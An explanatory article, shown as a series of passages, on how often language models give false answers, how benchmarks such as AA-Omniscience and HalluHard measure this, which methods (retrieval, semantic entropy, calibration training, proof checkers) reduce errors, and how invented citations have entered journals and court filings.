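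Preference training seems to contribute separately to guessing. Moon compared the four open models before and after this stage. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy stayed almost the same. However, their scores under the stated penalty improved, so greater overconfidence did not simply mean more harmful guessing. The weak abstaining components that Nguyen and colleagues found inside models may also help explain why models guess, or they may result from training that seldom rewarded abstention.

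The failure of models to respond to penalties stated in a prompt doesn't rule out scoring in training as the main cause of guessing, because a habit already in a model's parameters might well persist after the prompt announced a new rule. Changing the reward during training is a better test. Moon reports that in the research behind *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained for a single penalty each did better at high penalties than a confidence threshold applied from outside, while one model trained to handle many penalties responded only weakly to them. This supports the view that rewards affect whether models abstain, but it doesn't show that leaderboards are the main reason today's models guess. The evidence fits better with scoring as one cause among several.

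### Have the leaderboards changed?

Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. OpenAI argues that adding such measures is not enough, because models will keep learning to guess as long as the main benchmarks reward lucky guesses.

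The main tests appear to have changed little. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examined four that it describes as dominating the leaderboards: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. None gives credit for abstaining. All four date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how researchers design new tests. Converting an old test would be fairly easy, since the questions can stay the same with an added sentence stating the penalty for wrong answers. Running it at several penalties costs more, but not much by the industry's standards. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their whole experiment.

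## How often are current models wrong?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 1.1 to 3.7 per cent of the reasoning version's claims were false, depending on the test, when the model wrote long answers about well-documented subjects without web access. Six months later, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 64.8 per cent for the same model, also without web access. Both figures can be right, because a model's error rate depends on how it is tested.

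Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions. FActScore, one of OpenAI's tests, consists of requests for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. Fan and colleagues chose specialised topics in law, medicine, research and programming, and except in programming they also counted a claim as a failure if its cited source didn't support it. Access to search also affects the results, and the rates in OpenAI's tests fell to between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent with browsing switched on. Long answers make more claims than short ones, so they have more chances to include an error. Finally, the same errors can be reported as a share of claims, of whole answers, of all the questions asked, or of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and these percentages can be very different.

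### One test, three rankings

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's error rate depends on the denominator. Researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, introduced this set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The tested model answers in its own words, without a search engine or other tools, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

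In October 2026 the company replaced the question set with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it filtered out saturated questions, meaning those that had become too easy to tell models apart, and the 600 questions it had already published. It also repaired ambiguous questions and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Three measures come out of the grading:

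- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100.
- The conditional hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which includes partial answers and abstentions.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on two of these in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures is the error rate, so Fable got about 12 per cent of the questions wrong. It failed to get 21 per cent right, and 12 out of 21 is a conditional rate of about 57 per cent. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 per cent.)

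Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest conditional rate, at 4 per cent. Its error rate is 4 per cent of whatever share of the questions it didn't get right, so it can't be above 4 per cent of all questions. The net-score ranking supplies a lower limit. The top three places belong to Fable at different effort settings, the third with a score of 64, so Carbon's score is no higher than that. If a is Carbon's accuracy in per cent, then:

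a − 0.04 × (100 − a) ≤ 64

This gives an accuracy of at most about 65 per cent and an error rate of at least about 1.4 per cent. Carbon therefore makes between a ninth and a third as many errors as Fable, but leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer. The table compares both models with two invented ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Conditional rate |
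|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at the highest accuracy it could have | 65% | 1.4% | 33% | 64 | 4% |
| Invented model that always guesses | 85% | 15% | 0% | 70 | 100% |
| Invented model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy rewards knowledge but, as on most leaderboards, does not penalize wrong guesses. A model can improve its conditional rate by being cautious, and the useless model in the last row has a perfect one. In the real ranking, LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8 per cent, though it probably knows few of the answers because it has only 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name.

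The conditional rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions in 100 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its conditional rate is 10 of the 40 it did not get right, or 25 per cent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the 30 it abstained on, it makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. This may explain some of Fable's 57 per cent, since a model that knows most of the answers has few questions left to abstain on.

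The net score's penalty of 1 point per error is a compromise, and a higher penalty would favour Carbon. If Carbon's accuracy is 65 per cent, the most it could be, it overtakes Fable once the penalty reaches about 1.3 points. If its accuracy is only 50 per cent, the penalty has to reach about 2.9 points.

Artificial Analysis combines the two measures differently in its overall index of model ability, where accuracy counts for 10 per cent of the total and the conditional rate for 5. On that formula, a model with Carbon's conditional rate would tie with Fable at an accuracy of about 52 per cent, although its net score would be 50 to Fable's 67. The company's two formulas can therefore rank the same models differently.

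### The scores of late 2025

In the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), released in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest conditional rate because it often abstained. The announcement gives that rate as 28 per cent in one place and 26 in another. Haiku wasn't one of the three exceptions, so even at the higher rate it can't have answered more than 22 per cent of the questions correctly.

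Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with a net score of 13, well ahead of the 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Unlike Claude, it scored well through high accuracy despite a high conditional rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives its accuracy as 54 per cent and its conditional rate as 88 per cent. The conditional rate covers only the 46 per cent of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40 per cent of all questions. The next release, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, cut the conditional rate by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By spring 2026, the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 57 per cent, for GPT-5.5, and the lowest conditional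 rate was 17 per cent, for Grok 4.20.

Gemini 3 Pro's 13 and Fable's 67 come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure a year's progress. It is fairly certain that scores have improved, though. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original because the easy questions are gone, so the change should have lowered the newer scores. It's impossible to tell from the net scores alone how much of the rise comes from knowing more and how much from guessing less.

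### When the answer has to cite a source

AA-Omniscience uses short, separate questions. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is closer to how people use a chatbot for professional work. It has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on medical guidelines, 250 on research and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

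Outside programming, a judging model splits each answer into single claims, searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The reference is real and correct, but SimpleQA's designers required answers that don't change over time, so checking only that the paper exists would miss the error.

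A true statement with a bad citation fails this standard, so the results below, from February 2026, are rates of hallucination rather than falsehood. For the first three subjects, they are the percentage of claims that fail. For programming, they are the percentage of answers that contain at least one invented package, import or function call.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
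|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the error rates above are probably out of date. Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's average rate but slightly raised its rate in programming, and it made no difference to GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions.

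On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5 per cent of Opus's claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Part of the reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also suggest that papers' titles appear in many places on the web, while their details are often only in the papers themselves.

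The averages in the last column are hard to interpret because they combine shares of claims with shares of answers. For Opus with search, the rates in medicine (29.2 per cent of claims) and programming (29.0 per cent of answers) are almost the same but measure different things. If a medical answer makes five claims and each has a 29.2 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 82 per cent.

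In the subjects that required citations, error rates rose as conversations went on. The model predicts from text that includes its own earlier answers, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. In programming, error rates fell because the requests usually narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate of unsupported claims. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 per cent with no reasoning to 28.8 with a little, rose to 33.5 with a medium amount and fell to 25.7 with a lot. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45 per cent throughout, while the number of different references in its sampled claims grew from 734 to 1,073. If the rate is constant, an answer with more claims contains more unsupported ones.

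A side experiment used 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made more errors on the real ones. This fits the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name suppresses the model's default of not answering. A test built only from invented names would therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

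The judging model also makes mistakes. Two people labelled more than 120 claims by whether the source supported them. They agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with their consensus 87.9 per cent of the time. A gap of two or three points between models in HalluHard therefore probably doesn't mean much.

### Answers that change from day to day

AA-Omniscience tests a model on each question only once, so it can't show whether the model's answers change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested for such changes in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, its staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

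Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many chatbot answers were reliable, and that no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A few answers were plainly inconsistent, and one model dropped a coherent answer altogether.

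With 22 questions, the study is more useful for finding kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are. The failures it found would also be hard for a user to notice. An outdated answer about benefit rules looks like a current one, and asking again may produce a different answer without showing which is right.

Artificial Analysis measures consistency in another of its tests, on data analysis, by giving credit for a question only if the model gets it right on all five attempts. A model with a 95 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 77 per cent of the questions if the attempts were independent (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). In practice the figure would usually be higher, because some questions are consistently easier than others.

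### From one claim to a whole document

The same arithmetic applies to the claims in a document. If each claim has a probability r of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a document with n claims contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a document with 100 claims has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13.

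| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 100 claims | 500 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with browsing got 1 per cent of claims wrong. At that rate, most reports with 100 claims would contain a mistake. To keep the chance of a mistake in such a report below 5 per cent, the model could get only about one claim in 2,000 wrong.

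Real errors aren't independent. HalluHard's repeated references show that one mistake can produce others, and a misread source can cause errors throughout a page. Clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer documents. Suppose that, out of 100 reports with 100 claims each, 10 contain 20 errors each and the other 90 contain none. The error rate is still 2 per cent per claim, but only 10 per cent of the reports are affected, compared with about 87 per cent if the errors were independent. The share of reports affected matters a great deal to a reader, but it can't be worked out from the per-claim rate alone.

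One invented fact about a client's case may be enough to make a legal memo unusable. In a test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, a model drafts legal documents from a file of source material and scores zero on any task where its work contains even one material hallucination. Harvey's earlier studies found that experts choosing between two otherwise thorough drafts often decided by whether a draft contained such a hallucination. The test checks only claims about the facts in the file, so it would not catch an invented precedent.

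### What the trend supports

Newer and larger models usually make fewer errors on the same questions. In HalluHard, without search or extra reasoning, the average error rate was 85.1 per cent for GPT-5 nano, 75.9 for GPT-5 mini, 71.8 for GPT-5 and 58.8 for the later GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues also found that the larger models made fewer errors among the three sizes of Claude 4.5. These results and the rise in AA-Omniscience scores are good evidence that error rates on hard factual questions are falling.

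Error rates on hard tests are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users see errors. Test designers look for questions that current models get wrong and remove those that have become too easy, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1. Published error rates on these tests can therefore stay high even as models improve. Fable's 12 per cent error rate is for difficult questions answered from memory, and its rate could be far lower on the questions people typically ask, with a search engine available.

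Developers' own figures, on the other hand, may understate how often models are wrong. A company chooses which tests to report, and GPT-5's rates of around 1 per cent come from subjects that the web covers thoroughly. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises a related worry about Google's factuality test, since Google's own model came first. Google kept part of the test private and accepts models from other companies, which should limit any advantage. The article also points out that newsroom work involves messier material and more time pressure than a benchmark can reproduce.

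Measuring everyday reliability would require checking every claim in a random sample of real conversations, which is expensive and raises privacy problems. Full Fact's daily questions, which cover only a small part of what people ask, are among the closer substitutes, along with tests of AI answers about news.

There is even less evidence for languages other than English. Artificial Analysis describes its main index, which includes AA-Omniscience, as an English-language suite. For 15 other languages, among them Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, Artificial Analysis uses about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. These can show that a model knows less in Yoruba than in English, but not how often it would invent an answer in Yoruba when it could have abstained, because every question comes with four answers to choose from.

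## Which methods reduce errors, and what do they leave?

The major developers now let their chatbots fetch documents to help answer a user's question. This method, called retrieval, addresses two causes of error. If a birthday was missing from the training data, the model can find it on a web page. Guo and Li also point out that a model's limited memory is no longer the bottleneck when the facts are stored outside the model.

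### Looking things up

A retrieval system first ranks documents, such as court decisions or web pages, by how well they match the question. Some systems look for shared keywords. Others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and pick the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The system then adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model predicts its answer from the longer text. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If asked when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model with retrieval can copy the year from a legal database instead of relying on what it retained from training.

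In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools on just over 200 questions. The makers had advertised retrieval as a solution to hallucination, and one promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers read the answers by hand and counted as hallucinations those that contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 per cent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same rate as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent of the questions, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

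Those percentages are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still worth knowing. Sometimes the system found the wrong document. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Sometimes the law had changed. The same tool presented a rule as valid and cited the decision that overturned it. In other cases the system found the right document but misread it. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis's hallucinations and 20 per cent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's.

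A better search engine would fix only some of this. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) observes that ranking by similarity finds texts on the same subject as a claim but doesn't show whether they support it. A decision that overturns a rule may well discuss that rule at length, so it can rank highly as a source for a claim that the rule still applies.

In a newer test, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built their own systems from two kinds of search and four language models. They asked these systems 317 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and about a national civil code in French. With the best combination, keyword search with GPT-5, 20.1 per cent of GDPR answers and 8.3 per cent of civil code answers contained at least one claim that the documents did not support. Yet only 1.5 and 1.2 per cent of individual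 claims were unsupported. If errors at those rates occurred independently, they would affect about 24 and 9 per cent of answers of that length, close to the observed rates. The errors were therefore spread over many answers, so a user could not avoid them by discarding a few bad ones.

On another 142 questions, which a legal expert wrote for the study, the same system's rates were 22.5 per cent for the GDPR and 33.8 per cent for the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that their findings carry over to new questions. The smallest model was indeed weak on these too, but the best system on them used the older GPT-4. The rates are also rough. On the original civil code questions, the GPT-5 system's rate was 8.3 per cent, but counting only the claims that the evidence contradicts gives 16.6 per cent, even though the broader count should include all of those claims.

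Some of the expert's questions contained a false premise, such as that the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GPT-5 system made no unsupported claims on the 13 such questions in the first set, but it did on 8 of the 26 about the GDPR in the second. Retrieval is a poor defence here because laws seldom list the rules they don't contain. A search for the registry will return passages about assessments, and the model has to infer that there is no registry from the fact that the passages don't mention one.

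Long research reports written by models also often cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links, then fetched the linked pages and had another model compare them with the claims. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent of the pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported the claims only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a relevant page will therefore miss most of the bad citations.

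When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its claims with adequate support fell from 79 to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages. Part of the fall may also come from the scoring method. It treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every unlinked sentence before it, so one link can produce several failures.

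### Asking the same question ten times

Asking a model the same question several times can show that it is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement.

The difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in many ways. The method therefore samples about ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest version it then computes

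semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c and the sum runs over the groups. The result is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers scatter. The table applies the formula to invented sets of ten answers.

| Question | Answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which country has fado as its national music? | Portugal (10) | 0 |
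| What does the drug sotorasib target? | KRAS G12C (6), KRAS G12D (4) | 0.67 |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | Yes (10) | 0 |

A system can withhold any answer whose semantic entropy is above some threshold. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an entropy that ignored meaning and 50 per cent for chance. Researchers call this measure AUROC. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date.

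The method also works on longer texts, such as biographies. A program splits the text into separate claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. The sampling takes a lot of compute, though *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a method that matches the original performance with 41 per cent fewer samples on average.

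The myth about knuckles in the last row of the table gets the same perfect score as the truth about fado. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this failure in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected errors that four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters repeated in all 15 extra samples. On these errors the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54, mostly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On errors that varied between samples it was between 0.82 and 0.92.

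Repeated errors may also make up a growing share of the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues compared models of increasing size and found that varying errors became much rarer, while repeated ones stayed level or became slightly more common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the answers that models gave identically every time were wrong. Both studies predate today's best models, but the reason for the failure doesn't depend on the model. A model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a fact, so its samples can agree on a wrong answer.

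Conflicting documents can produce the same false confidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a filter that combined agreement between samples, agreement between rewordings of the question, and overlap with the supplied text. In ten cases, the right response was to abstain because two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o tended to pick one source and stick to it, and the filter let seven of the ten answers through. A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten, but it also led to one needless abstention on ten answerable questions. The test was tiny and the models are old, but the results are a good reason to combine methods that fail in different cases.

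### Training a model to hold back

Unlike sampling, reinforcement learning can change the model itself, for example by penalising wrong answers but not abstentions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty builds in one level of caution, which may suit neither a student nor a surgeon. Wu and colleagues varied the confidence target in the prompt during training, but reported that the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets.

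Damani and colleagues instead train a model to give a confidence figure with its answer. A standard way to reward honest figures uses the squared gap between the confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when q equals p, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its real chance of being right. When p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 if the model claims certainty and 0.24 if it states 60 per cent.

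Used alone, this penalty lets a model give an answer that is certainly wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this. If an answer has probability p of being right, its best possible average score is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model scores highest by giving its most likely answer. But the reward only makes the stated confidence accurate. A model that states 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is still wrong in four answers out of ten, and somebody has to decide what to do with such answers.

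*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for answering from documents, estimates confidence from the average probability of the tokens in the answer instead of asking the model for a figure. This requires no extra sampling. Like semantic entropy, the signal is probably poor at detecting errors that a model repeats every time. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63 on such errors.

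A model can abstain far more often and still answer many questions incorrectly. In Kalai and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini abstained much more often than o4-mini, but 57 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. Prompting also leaves many errors. With Zong and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on 64 per cent of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but still answered the other 36 per cent incorrectly.

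For arbitrary facts, Guo and Li's theorem limits what any such filter can do. The developer can choose how many right answers to give up for fewer wrong ones, but improving that tradeoff requires more information.

### Longer reasoning and second opinions

Reasoning before answering helps a model recall some facts that it has stored but can't produce directly, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests. It can't recover a birthday the model never saw, and in HalluHard more reasoning didn't reliably reduce unsupported claims.

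A second model may not share the first model's errors, and can then help detect them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen repeated one error every time. In a test of error detection, a probe on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B detected that model's repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on the activity of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed the same answers raised this to 0.879. The best combination put 85 per cent of the weight on the Llama probe, so Qwen's activity added little.

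A check for agreement would therefore pass about ten out of 100 repeated errors, or somewhat more if the second model makes some of the same errors only occasionally. On the other 90 or so, the models disagree, which is a useful warning but doesn't establish which of them is right. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training data. If so, models that learned from the same web pages will share some of those misconceptions, and each model added to the check will help less than the one before.

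A system can use several models without any of them checking the others. In many research systems, one model searches, another takes notes and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. In three open-source systems, they tested whether each model's sentences followed from the material it had received and kept the right citations. Models that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, a model that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62 per cent.

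In AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7 per cent of the errors came from the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of those were fabrications, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. These changes raised the share of claims that the citations supported by 5 per cent. The study used a language model as the judge, which agreed with human verdicts on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. A second model seems to help more when it works from the original source than when it builds on the first model's text.

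### What a mechanical checker can exclude

Some checks need no language model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by ten systems did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. Most of these pages had probably never existed. The researchers wrote an 83-line program that requests each address and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. When models could run this program on their own answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

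An invented web address won't load, however often the model repeats it. But checking links helps only if the model acts on the result, and GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the link-checking program had rejected, in some cases for 14 rounds. The program also left 10 to 20 per cent of links unclassified, often because a site blocked it or required payment. Rao and colleagues test only whether a page exists, so a working link passes even if the page contradicts the claim it is cited for.

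In mathematics, a program can check the proof that supports a claim. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step in such a proof must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel tests each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both this proof and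 a later version of 76,000 lines with separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Suppose a model writes a proof of 76,000 lines and has an independent 99.99 per cent chance of getting each line right. The chance that every line is right is 0.9999⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,000. But if a proof checker tests every line, the model can rewrite each one that fails until the checker accepts it. The model's error rate then determines how long the work takes, but not whether the finished steps are valid.

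People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Suppose a careless author wrote the theorem only about zeros whose real part is greater than 1. There are no such zeros, so any statement about all of them is true, including the statement that their real part is ½. Lean would accept a short proof of this theorem, but it wouldn't help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

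Definitions can mislead in the same way. In Lean's standard library, 1/0 equals 0, a convenient convention that may surprise a mathematician reading a formula with a division in it. Someone must also check the axioms, which Lean can list, to confirm that the author added none. A second, separately written kernel guards against a fault in the first. These checks take care, but they are much less work than reading the whole proof, because the statement fits in a few lines.

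The same approach works wherever fixed rules determine whether a claim is correct. A program can check arithmetic, or whether software meets a formal specification. Proving a fact about the world requires at least one premise that the rules don't supply. Given a date of birth and today's date, a checker can prove a person's age, but the date of birth comes from a record, and a clerk may have copied it wrongly. Claims about the world are also harder to state formally than mathematical claims, whose terms have agreed definitions. Lawyers, for example, can argue for years about what a court decided.

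A simple program can still rule out invented quotations by searching the source for the exact words, but it would not have caught another error that Magesh and colleagues found. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' "full intellectual property protection" for what they made in the online game *Second Life*. Those words appear in the decision, but the court was describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced.

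## How do false outputs enter records that people rely on?

Invented references keep getting into print, even though looking one up usually takes less than a minute. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. He didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI (the identifier that should lead to the cited work) didn't lead to the preprint. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report that a language model had suggested the reference and that, according to one of the paper's authors, it got into the draft by accident. Cabanac reported the error in January, and the journal corrected it in March.

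A model produced this false reference, the authors put it in a paper under their own names, the journal published it, and Google Scholar indexed it. It looked more trustworthy after each step, because people who would check a chatbot's answer seldom check a journal's reference list. As far as anyone knows, nobody lied. The error was caught by luck, because the man whose work the paper had miscited studies fabricated papers and happened to get a notification. Otherwise another author might have copied the reference, or a developer might have trained a model on it.

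### Courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such errors in court. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most involve invented citations, though some involve false quotations or other arguments. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions that he includes as a judgment call. The list therefore can't include invented cases that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't mention. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to get.

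One of the earliest cases is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury lawsuit against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they asked ChatGPT for cases. They filed a document citing at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for what they did after the challenge. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

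The lawyers in *Mata* failed at the second step by signing text they hadn't checked. They then made matters worse by asking the model that had produced the errors to confirm them. The other side caught the errors by looking up the cases, but opponents don't always do this. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the city's lawyer hadn't told the court about fabrications in the opposing brief. She said she had concentrated on the part that concerned the city.

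Real names make invented cases harder to spot. In Arizona, a judge found that 12 of the 19 cases cited in a brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" (Cronkite News, 2025). Three of them didn't exist but carried the initials of real judges on the same court. Lawyers can also pick up invented cases without opening a chatbot. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that it came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

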